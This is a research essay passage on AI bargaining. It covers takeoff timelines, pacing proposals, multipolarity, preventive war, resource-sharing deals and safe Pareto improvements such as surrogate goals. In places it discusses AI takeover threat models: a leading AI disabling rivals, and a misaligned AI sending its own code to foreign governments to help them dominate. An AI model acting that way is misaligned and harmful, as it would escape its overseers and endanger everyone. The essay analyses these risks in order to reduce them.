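Forecasts differ by years. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (Kwa, February 2026) bases its forecast on a model with only eight parameters. In November, Cotra found that naively extrapolating the compounding at Anthropic leads to superintelligence within a year. The two forecasts don't contradict each other outright, because they describe different milestones and Kwa's came before METR's investigation. But anyone planning research on bargaining has to allow for both, since a five-year programme would fit before Kwa's date but would have barely started by Cotra's.

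We can't infer the length of takeoff from either date, though people often treat an early date as implying a fast takeoff. AI research could be fully automated in 2027 and then run into a shortage of computing power, which would leave years for correction. Or automation could come in 2032 and lead to superintelligence within weeks. In the second case, people would have more time to prepare beforehand but hardly any to learn from the systems whose bargaining worries them. This would most limit work that needs access to those systems, such as testing how they bargain.

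### How policy could lengthen the interval

Governments and companies can also change the pace. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlined legislation that would make a company wait before using a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.

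With such a wait, a chain of models in which each helps build the next can grow by at most one model per waiting period, however fast research becomes. But the word "significantly" leaves room for evasion, since a company could make many improvements that are each too small to trigger the wait.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports. Forecasters have estimated what such measures would achieve, using models from the AI Futures Project:

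| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait (Lifland) | about 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait (Lifland) | about 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| One six-week delay in pretraining (Lifland) | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |

Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are modest because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Amodei had hoped that pacing might give an extra year or two.

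Four more months could still be useful, because in the example with two-month rounds they would add two rounds to a four-month interval and cut the chance that a flaw survives from 64 to 41 percent. The 37 days gained from a 14-day wait would be too short for even one more round. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer almost too inadequate for words and compares AI companies to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who ought to stop the car.

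Lifland welcomes the wait but thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so this would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports Amodei saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, any company that waited alone would lose ground, and several rivals stay close to the lead.

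The waiting period may help bargaining more than these delays suggest. Parekh notes that Anthropic's safety and security staff may use a new model during the 14 days. They could ask it to look for flaws in the bargaining policies of existing AIs before anyone uses it to build a stronger one. The model's help would then come a little earlier relative to the danger, whereas a delay alone would postpone both. This only works if someone has prepared the questions beforehand, since two weeks is a short time to plan a research programme.

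Pachocki's proposal replaces the fixed wait with a condition. As Kaplan describes it, companies would set "common limits" based on loss and other measures, and commit not to cross each one until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. For bargaining, the milestone could be AI advisers reliably catching bad commitments. Unlike a fixed wait, this guarantees that the milestone comes before the next limit is crossed, but it needs a good test, and companies under pressure may be tempted to choose an easy one. A limit on loss alone would also be easy to get around. Lorica relays Anthropic's worry that companies would put more into reinforcement learning, or spend the time finding better ways to train.

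A slowdown also adds risk if some of the danger grows with calendar time, because tense relations between AI-equipped powers would last longer. And none of these proposals stops the AIs already in use from learning about their rivals or binding themselves in the meantime. A commitment race might take only an afternoon, so it could easily happen during a 90-day pause in building stronger models. To gain time for correcting bargaining policies, developers would also have to keep existing AIs from making high-stakes commitments during the pause.

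## How early and late multipolarity change the urgency

A commitment race needs at least two contestants, and takeoff speed affects whether there will be two. Developers usually describe a lead over a rival in months, but the advantage it gives in a conflict depends on how much AI improves in those months. Suppose one "step" of progress makes the previous generation of AI clearly inferior. At one step a year, a developer with a half-year lead is half a step ahead, and the rival can still fight back. At eight steps a year, the same lead is four steps, and the rival may have very little to bargain with. So although a fast takeoff leaves people the least time to correct a bargaining policy, it may also leave the leading AI with no one to bargain with.

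If progress accelerates, the leader's advantage in ability grows even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. In the earlier example, AI ability first doubles in six months and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time. A six-month lead equals one doubling at the start, but three doublings by the time the follower begins its fifth.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used this conversion to argue that even in a fairly gradual takeoff, one project might become able to take over the world. He started from Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the pace, 30 years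 of progress would take between about four months and three years, so a lead of that length might be enough. He put the chance that some project gets such a lead at 30 percent or more.

His scenario slightly overstates the leader's advantage. He equates a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but if progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, the lead is worth only 5 to 50 years. It reaches his 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

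In Kokotajlo's model, a project can get ahead without making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined, because everyone can use what others publish, while each project keeps some discoveries to itself. Suppose a leader makes 12 discoveries a month, nine rivals make 10 each, and all of them publish half. After a year everyone has the same 612 public discoveries, the leader has 72 private ones, and each rival has 60. The leader made less than an eighth of the discoveries but is still ahead, though by only 12 out of nearly 700. Hoarding therefore matters much more if discoveries also speed up further discovery, as Kokotajlo expects.

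### When one system prevails

In *The polarity problem*, a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when a single AI will end up in control and when several will. In their simplest model, the first AI to complete takeoff immediately prepares an attack that would permanently disable its rival. The rival completes takeoff later and immediately prepares a defence. The first AI wins if

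attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the rival is 15 days behind, and its defence takes three days. The defence is ready on day 18, so both AIs survive. If the attack instead takes six days and the rival is 60 days behind, the attack is ready long before the rival can start on a defence. Someone who is fairly confident that a rival will be months behind, while attacks and defences take days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92 percent or more, based on illustrative numbers.

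The length of takeoff doesn't affect the outcome in this model because both AIs go through it. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that the shape of takeoff does matter. In his example, an AI needs nine months to reach the point where it drives most of its own improvement, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead then finishes three months before its rival reaches the nine-month point. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that in their model only the timing of attack and defence matters, not how much stronger the attacker is. They accept that the shape of takeoff would matter if relative strength affected the chance of victory, which seems more realistic.

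Speed also matters in their model if faster AIs plan faster. Suppose an attack takes 90 days, a defence takes 30, and the rival lags by 15. The rival's defence is ready on day 45, so both AIs survive. If both AIs become eight times as fast, the attack takes about 11 days and the rival's defence is ready on day 19, which is too late. This assumes the lag is still 15 days, perhaps because the rival was late in building a data centre. If the rival was instead behind on research that AI can also speed up eightfold, the lag shrinks in proportion and both AIs survive.

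The later versions of the model let the AIs choose what to do. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself, since a faster rival may already be preparing to attack. Having many rivals adds to this caution, because an attacker has to beat them all. With a 92 percent chance against each of five rivals, it would beat all five about 66 percent of the time if the chances were independent. (They might not be, since one clever attack could work on everyone.)

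All versions leave out bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a weaker AI would have no reason to make concessions, because the leader could take them and attack anyway. They acknowledge that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep a deal, in which case more AIs would survive. They tentatively prefer several survivors, since at least some would probably be aligned with humanity, but not if the survivors keep fighting. Making AIs harder to attack, as they advise, therefore increases the need for work on bargaining.

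### How close the leading developers are

A lead can disappear quickly. On 30 September 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon drew level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 points on an index of AI capabilities, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports. Google's previous full-size model had scored 30. (Its smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, so the jump was less sudden than it looks.)

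The lead has since changed several times. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the index on 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57, and Argon had 50. The next day Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later Google's next model scored 61 but ranked third, behind new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

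Three companies' public models are nearly tied on the index, which favours early multipolarity. But the index covers only the models that companies choose to show. Kokotajlo expects the leading companies to "go quiet" early in takeoff and keep their innovations to themselves, so public scores could stay close even if one company had a private lead. The scores also don't measure who has the most chips or whose government has the stronger army.

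Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, add many more AIs, but perhaps few as capable as the leading models. On the revised index, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, 12 points behind the leader, though its developer hadn't yet released the weights. The gap had been only three points on the old version. Most of the revised index uses private tests or held-out answers, so open models may have been further behind than they seemed.

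Theft could do more to close the gap. Kokotajlo doubts that leaks will become 10 or 100 times as frequent just because research speeds up, since the same kinds of people and institutions will be keeping the secrets. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But a thief who copies an AI's weights gets the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions the view that espionage could make any advantage short-lived, and raises the possibility that a misaligned AI would send its own code to foreign governments and offer to help them dominate the world.

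Even a lasting lead in AI might not remove a rival's ability to do harm. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in passages that appear in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) that a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, even against nuclear deterrents. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. An AI-equipped attacker would have to destroy or block nearly all such weapons at the first attempt, using a plan it had never tested in reality. Even if missile defences became perfect, the weaker state could smuggle bombs in.

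Rodriguez, summarising a podcast interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly calls dominance a gamble even with a first strike that is 95 percent effective. Such a strike would leave ten of 200 warheads. A very fast takeoff might still create a period in which a rival has had no time to adapt its forces.

If Fearon is right, a country can fall four steps behind in AI and others will still have to bargain with it over anything it would risk nuclear war for. Early multipolarity among states could then last longer than early multipolarity among AI developers.

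With more comparable powers, there are also more pairs that could make incompatible commitments. Three powers form three pairs, and five form ten. If each pair independently has a 2 percent chance of making incompatible commitments, the chance that at least one pair does is about 6 percent with three powers and 18 percent with five.

### Why close rivals may skip slow work

AIs could avoid some conflicts by becoming easier for others to inspect. Clifton describes how two AIs with secrets might do this. Each makes a copy of itself, the copies inspect each other, and they report back only what the two sides need to reach a deal. A military AI could then prove that it would win a war without revealing the weapon it would use.

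A developer that stops to build such AIs may fall behind, and the same delay sets it back further when AI is improving faster. Suppose the work takes three months. That sets the developer back a quarter of a step if AI advances one step a year, but two steps if it advances eight, which might be enough to lose everything. A developer with a long lead has time for the work but needs the result least. Two close rivals would both be better off if both did the work, but each may fear that the other will use the time to get ahead.

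Miles Brundage, writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. That makes it more likely that they would also skip transparency work, whose benefits come later and go partly to their rivals.

Close competition could also make AIs more hostile. If developers select whichever AI does best relative to its opponents, an AI can improve its chances of being selected by hurting an opponent, even if it also harms itself somewhat. Clifton compares this to the evolutionary pressures that may have produced spite in animals. Developers could address both spite and a lack of transparency much more easily before the race becomes close and fast, for instance by agreeing on common inspection tools or changing how they score AIs in training.

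### Shifts of power and preventive war

Rivals who expect war to be destructive can usually find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains this with a model from Fearon. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20 percent of what they are fighting over, each can expect to get 40 percent of the original total, on average, by fighting. Any split that gives both sides more than 40 percent is better for both than war.

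Closely matched rivals may still miss such a deal if both are overconfident. If each believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent from war, and no split can give both that much. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is stronger.

In *The polarity problem*, uncertainty about who is ahead protects rivals by making attacks riskier. But the AIs in that model can't make deals. If rivals can bargain, the same uncertainty can prevent a deal that would have kept the peace.

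A coming shift of power can lead to war even if both sides agree about their chances. Fearon and another political scientist, Robert Powell, attributed this to the rising side's inability to commit now to what it will do once it is stronger. Suppose A and B are equally strong this year, but B's AI will soon be far better. This year's resources are worth 1, those of all later years are worth 9, and war would destroy 20 percent of whatever remains to be divided. If A attacks now, it can expect half of 8, or 4. If it waits, its chance of winning falls to 10 percent, so B has to leave it only what it could expect from a later war, which is 10 percent of 7.2, or 0.72. Even if B hands over everything this year, A gets only 1.72 by waiting, so it attacks.

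Both would prefer a peace in which A always gets 45 percent. But before A decides whether to attack, B would have to bind itself to those terms and A would have to verify that B has done so.

If the shift is smaller, the two sides can still reach a deal. If A's chance of winning falls only to 45 percent, A can expect 3.24 from later years, and B can make up the difference out of this year's resources. In this example, peace fails only if A's chance falls below about 42 percent within the year. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon in which rational rivals may reliably avoid war when power shifts continuously. Fast shifts also leave the weaker side less time to find allies or come to terms. A fast takeoff is therefore especially dangerous while the rivals are still close enough in power to fight.

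Fear of a shift in power may be enough to provoke an attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor to stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that AI could give the United States a decisive advantage over its rivals, but they warn that a rival government that believes it could may be tempted to attack first. Such a government may not distinguish between American companies and the American state. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated Google DeepMind's abilities in AI as an extension of American power.

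Patell and Guest discuss how the United States could reassure such a government, and why this would be difficult. A penalty that makes a promise believable today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Its leaders may also change, or may want different things once they could get away with more. Reassurance becomes easier if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, or expects to catch up later. The promise then only has to make an attack seem not worth the risk until the danger passes.

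Rendall and colleagues note that such a war might not happen, since policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear power over its data centres would be extraordinarily risky. They think an attack becomes more likely if the other side's AIs are visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open AI race might be safer, because she sees the main danger as a long period in which nobody knows what rivals can do. Brundage considers the speed itself dangerous. Both could be right about different stages, since a faster race shortens the period of uncertainty but makes power shift faster within it. Kreps's view also depends on the race being open, and rivals who fear an attack have good reason to hide their progress.

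Preventive war gives early work a deadline that doesn't depend on AI commitment ability. Human leaders would probably make the decision, perhaps with AI advice, and they could change their minds until the last moment. The danger begins when one side comes to believe that it is about to lose its ability to resist, which could happen before any AI can bind itself. Useful preparation includes ways to verify restraint, and perhaps agreements between great powers to share future resources while they are still unsure who will dominate, an idea discussed in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*

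### Rivals who come later

Suppose one AI gets through takeoff far ahead of everyone else. It can study bargaining for years before it meets an equal, with better advisers than anyone has today and no visible rival about to commit first. Someone who expects this outcome has much less reason to rush work on AI bargaining.

The counterargument is that a policy fixed before any rival appears still governs the later meeting. In *The Commitment Races problem*, two AIs bound themselves to punish bullies before they knew of each other, and the many years before they met did not prevent their war. Suppose that while a policy can still be changed, people or AIs find and fix a particular flaw at an average rate of once every ten years. The chance that the flaw survives for 50 years is then under 1 percent, but it is certain to survive if the AI bound itself to the policy on the first day.

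An AI might bind itself even when it has no rival, for several reasons. It may have had weaker rivals during takeoff and adopted a policy to deal with them. Its developers may have fixed its values to guard against misalignment, and fixed its attitude to threats in the process. Or it may want its commitments in place before anyone can learn about it. None of these reasons would justify a binding policy towards every future rival, but an AI in a hurry, or its developers, might overlook that.

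How much early work can help also depends on where the later rivals come from. Some may split off from the leader, as successor AIs or distant colonies that grow independent. Before they separate, the leader can decide how they will treat one another and give them the same standard of fairness. If both sides in the earlier example follow Kalai–Smorodinsky, one demands ⅔ and the other ⅓, so their demands add up to exactly the whole. But sharing a policy doesn't help if the policy is aggressive. Two copies of an AI that always demands 60 percent are as sure to clash as two unrelated AIs with that policy. The leader can easily change the policy before the split, but may have to negotiate afterwards.

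The leader can't make such arrangements with a distant civilisation that developed separately. Clifton suggests that a complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that others could discover it only through computationally demanding simulations. Greater intelligence might therefore not be enough to prove one's intentions. Research on such meetings could be very valuable, but most of it can wait if contact is far off and the leader keeps its policy open. Making sure that the leader does so is urgent.

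Some parties might be able to bargain without ever meeting, through "acausal" trade, in which each works out how the other reasons and chooses its own policy in response. Having no rival nearby would then do little to reduce the urgency, because others could be responding to an AI's reasoning from the moment it starts to think about them. Kokotajlo expects this to make bluffing impossible and to put constant pressure on AIs to commit before they have thought for long. He worries that an AI with good values could get into so many fights with other value systems that we would wish we had built one that only wanted paperclips. These concerns depend on whether acausal bargaining is real and whether early AIs would take it seriously.

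The case for early work is therefore much narrower if rivals come late. It supports keeping the leader from binding itself too soon, and gives little reason to finish a theory of bargaining before takeoff. If rivals come early, people may also need working verification tools, credible ways to show restraint and AIs that don't gain from hurting opponents. The public rankings of late 2026 point towards early rivals, although a much faster takeoff could turn a small lead into a large one. The four combinations give different reasons to hurry or to wait:

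| | Early rivals | Late rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Work is most urgent here. Power shifts steeply, rivals can't spare time for transparency, and people have few chances to correct a bad policy. Most of the preparation has to come before takeoff. | Work is urgent mainly to stop the leader from binding itself during takeoff. If its policy stays open, it can do most of the research later. Countries about to fall behind may still attack before it gains its lead. |
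| **Gradual takeoff** | Work is fairly urgent, because serious disputes may arise for years before AIs can verify each other's promises. But people can learn from small disputes, and AI assistants may arrive in time to help. | Work is least urgent here. The leader has time and good advice both during takeoff and after it. Early work matters if the leader commits too soon or passes on attitudes that its successors see no reason to question. |

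## When waiting also closes off good agreements

An AI that puts off every commitment for as long as possible avoids binding itself in ignorance, which could start a war that nobody can undo. But it may also miss agreements that depend on the parties not knowing how things will turn out. For example, an insurer will cover a house against a lightning strike only before it happens.

### Sharing resources before anyone is ahead

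In March 2026, Forethought applied the same reasoning to great powers. Suppose the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of becoming able to seize nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. They could instead agree now that each will get 5,000.

The value of this deal depends on how much each power cares about having more. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase is worth the same, and going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of 10,000 is 4 and that of 1 is 0, so the gamble averages 2, the logarithm of 100. Each power would therefore accept 100 units for certain in place of the gamble, and the deal offers it fifty times as much.

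This gain comes entirely from risk aversion. A power that valued every unit equally would consider the gamble worth 5,000.5 units and narrowly reject the deal.

The gain shrinks as it becomes clearer who will win. If a power's chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 10,000^*p* units to it, and it won't accept less than that in a deal. Whatever remains of the 10,000 units is the gain that the two can share:

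| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Gain left to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader and the rival would both accept an even split until the leader's chance passes about 92 percent. Above that, the leader wants more than half, and at 99 percent the rival can get at most 880 units.

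Suppose the two powers wait until one of them has a 99 percent chance, and then divide the remaining gain equally. The leader gets about 9,560 units and the other about 440. Before they know who will lead, each values that prospect at about 2,050 units. This is much better than no deal, but less than half of what each could have had by signing at the start.

The example assumes the two agree on the odds. Overconfidence could prevent a deal, but only if it were extreme. If each believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning, each values the gamble at 3,981 units and still prefers 5,000. If each believes it has a 95 percent chance, each wants at least 6,310, and the total available can't cover both demands.

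### Whether the deal would hold

Whoever pulls ahead could break the deal and take the other 5,000 units, and may by then have little to fear from any penalty. Forethought considers several remedies:

- **Growing in step.** Both powers expand in proportion, so that no single breach can be decisive and each can punish small ones. They might also limit their defences, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did, so that each stays vulnerable to the other. But they would have to see what the other was building, and the decisive technologies may be easy to hide.
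- **Renewing the deal in stages.** A first agreement might cover only the next 20 years. The powers would then have a reason to race for the stronger position before the next round of talks.
- **Binding themselves through AI.** Each could hand decisions to AI systems that retaliate against breaches, or that damage their own side if it breaks the deal.
- **Building a joint enforcer.** They could set up an impartial military force, run by AI systems that both sides had helped to design.

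Forethought is unsure whether these would work but more hopeful than not. It concedes that leaders might find the most promising ones too strange or untested to rely on.

The AI-based remedies also require the powers to verify each other's systems. A deal is therefore possible only after verification is good enough and before one side is too far ahead to want an even split. If one side gets that far ahead before verification is good enough, there is no period in which a deal is possible.

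An early deal can also be unwise. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. A government could similarly sign away resources whose value it doesn't yet understand. The worry is that the parties will later see that their reasoning was poor even given what they knew at the time. Forethought distinguishes this from losing a fair bet, since buying home insurance isn't a mistake just because the house never burns down.

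One safeguard is a clause that lets a future AI model void the deal if it finds that the parties misjudged it when they signed. Another is a cap on how much individuals can commit, which Forethought suggests might be, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources.

Under Forethought's assumptions, the two powers could put a similar cap on an early agreement and still get much of the benefit. Suppose they agree only that the winner will give the loser 10 percent. Each then faces an even gamble between 9,000 and 1,000 units, which is worth 3,000 to it, or thirty times as much as having no deal. Even a promise of 1 percent raises the value from 100 to about 995. A modest agreement also carries less risk of regret, and less risk of betrayal because the winner has less to gain by breaking a small promise.

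### Making failed threats harmless

A resource-sharing deal settles who gets what, whereas safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) mostly leave that unchanged and reduce the damage when the parties fail to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* recounts that Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016 and that Tobias Baumann named them the following year. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* compares such a goal to a honeypot, which attracts threats that would otherwise target something valuable.

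*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Bob leaves some business decisions to an AI agent. Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless the business withdraws from the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the adverts, so she can threaten to burn the money instead.

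To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose Bob's withdrawal is worth $500 to Alice and costs him $500, and the adverts would do $1,000 of damage:

| | Agent gives in | Agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat of adverts** | Alice +$500, Bob −$500 | Alice −$100, Bob −$1,000 |
| **Threat to burn money** | Alice +$500, Bob −$500 | Alice −$100, Bob $0 |

If the agent gives in to either threat 70 percent of the time, Alice expects to gain $320 whichever threat she makes. Bob expects to lose $650 if she threatens adverts, but only $350 if she threatens to burn money.

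Alice still has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob can give her a reason by making the agent slightly more likely to give in to that threat. He could instead make the agent less likely to give in to threats of adverts, but this could backfire with people who ignore the surrogate goal and threaten adverts anyway.

Alice also has to believe that the agent really cares about burned money. If she suspects that it doesn't, she will go back to adverts. The two sides also may not know how attractive each threat is compared with the other, an obstacle Baumann discusses in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*.

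Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models a surrogate goal of this kind. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether the models responded to both in the same way. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a three-step method both worked much better than a simple instruction. In the three-step method, the model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into the ordinary threat, and responds to the translation in a fresh context. The fresh context helps because a model may be less likely to give in if its context shows that nobody will get hurt. This method also had the fewest side effects on the models' other behaviour. The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they show that the idea can work in simple cases, but not how well current models would do.

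### Replacing a war with an argument

Two parties can also work together to make their conflict harmless. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a commission, backed by an army, to decide whether to demand the desert. If both demand it, they fight a devastating war.

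Before the commissions decide, the two countries can change their instructions. Each commission may send only its leader, without an army, but must treat a clash between the leaders as if it were as bad as war. The countries' real payoffs are then as follows, with Aliceland's first:

| What the commissions decide | With armies | With leaders only |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
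| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, the result is now a harmless argument between two leaders instead of a war. In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, so under the old instructions there is war one time in 16. The new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. The countries don't need to know these probabilities to prefer the new instructions, since no outcome is worse for either of them than the one it replaces.

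Each country has to make its instruction conditional on the other's, because disarming alone would give the other country a reason to invade. A country that invades an unarmed one gets 5, and the unarmed country gets −5.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption could fail if the commissions find it hard to take a pretend war as seriously as a real one.

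### Renegotiation programs

Renegotiation programs reduce the harm from conflict without giving anyone a new goal. They appear in DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each party submits a program that can read the other's, and the program works like this:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it follows its original strategy.
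2. If so, it works out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes one that is at least as good for both.
4. If the other program proposes the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, both follow their original strategies.

In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, A and B are negotiating over which values to give a successor AI. A demands a 50 percent share, while B demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation programs, both make the same demands, but when these conflict, each attempts a takeover without the device. This isn't a good outcome, but it is better for both than doomsday.

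The parties might disagree about which improvement to choose, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues have a partial solution in which each program specifies a set of outcomes it would accept, depending on what the other program accepts. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party does at least as well as it would in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. An outcome is efficient if neither party can do better without the other doing worse.

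In their example, two people's AI assistants have to choose a time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second is worth 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants fail to agree, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. Each person's guaranteed payoff is 1, which is what they would get by accepting the other's favourite slot. So if both assistants insist on their own person's favourite, they can fall back on the third slot.

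### Why the safety net may come too late

The drawback of the fallback is that it makes insisting less risky. Suppose A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that B will insist on the second slot. Without a fallback, A expects 0.3 from insisting on the first slot and 0.9 from giving in, so A gives in. With a fallback to the third slot, A expects 1.2 from insisting and 1 from giving in, so A insists. B now gets 1, but would probably have got 3 without the fallback.

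B therefore has reason to ask for an assurance before joining. The Center on Long-Term Risk has two candidates:

- **Participation independence** means that A demands the same as it would have if B hadn't joined.
- **Foreknowledge independence** means that A demands the same as it would have if it had known, before choosing its demand, that B wouldn't join.

Suppose A decides to insist because it expects a fallback, and its program then insists whether or not B joins. This satisfies participation independence, since B wouldn't get better terms by staying out. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because A would have given in if it had known there would be no fallback. It is still unclear which condition B should require. Participation independence is enough in the model used by DiGiovanni and colleagues, where the parties choose their programs independently. Some researchers also want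 foreknowledge independence, which would at least ensure that having an SPI doesn't make an AI more aggressive towards those who won't use one.

If foreknowledge independence is necessary, an AI probably has to adopt a surrogate goal before making other bargaining commitments. Like Bob's agent, an AI that already has the goal cares whether Alice burns her money, so it has no reason to bargain more boldly just because the threat is harmless to Bob. But if Bob chooses the demands first, knowing that he will give his agent the surrogate goal later, he can be bolder because he won't suffer if a threat is carried out. Others may see this and refuse to go along with the surrogate goal.

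Early choices can remove the parties' reasons to agree to an SPI, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls "incentive lock-out." This might also happen when one party commits after the other. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units, war would leave both with nothing, and a fallback would replace war with 40 units for each. Before either commits, A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that both will insist on 60. The fallback would then be worth 8 units to A on average, if it didn't change anyone's demands. Now suppose A commits to demanding 60 first and B sees it. B will accept 40 to avoid a war, so A gets 60 without a fallback. If A agreed to a fallback now, B could refuse A's demand and still get 40, and A's share would fall from 60 to 40. A therefore no longer has a reason to agree to a fallback it would have welcomed before committing.

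This is similar to the case of the two great powers. A party wants protection against a bad outcome only until it knows that the outcome won't happen to it.

### What remains unproved

The example with A and B shows how moving second could rule out an SPI, but nobody has established how often it would. In unpublished work, Center on Long-Term Risk researchers found that the core argument of DiGiovanni and colleagues doesn't seem to depend on the parties committing independently, but the researchers still need to check this more carefully.

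The argument needs each party to believe that its willingness to renegotiate won't make others bargain harder against it. This is plausible if bargaining harder would disqualify them from the fallback. But rivals may not look that closely, and might treat anyone who uses SPIs as a softer target. The researchers have also found that the published procedure offers some rivals a fallback even if they bargain more aggressively. They think they can fix this by making the offer conditional, but haven't yet confirmed it.

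Finally, each party has to verify how the other's program would have responded to programs that nobody submitted. Otherwise B can't tell whether A is demanding more because B joined. Surrogate goals might avoid this, since a rival might only have to verify that the AI has the new goal and that its owner has left the bargaining to it. If so, getting the timing of surrogate goals right would become more important.

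Oesterheld has raised a broader question about why the parties should choose only between an SPI and the way they would otherwise have bargained. Even if the SPI is better for everyone, a party might do better still with a third strategy, such as refusing to give in to any threat.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Some SPIs need much less insight into an AI's reasoning. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards from the parties' actions. In their example, two countries dispute a sea passage opened by melting ice. If both just announce a claim, they share control and get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

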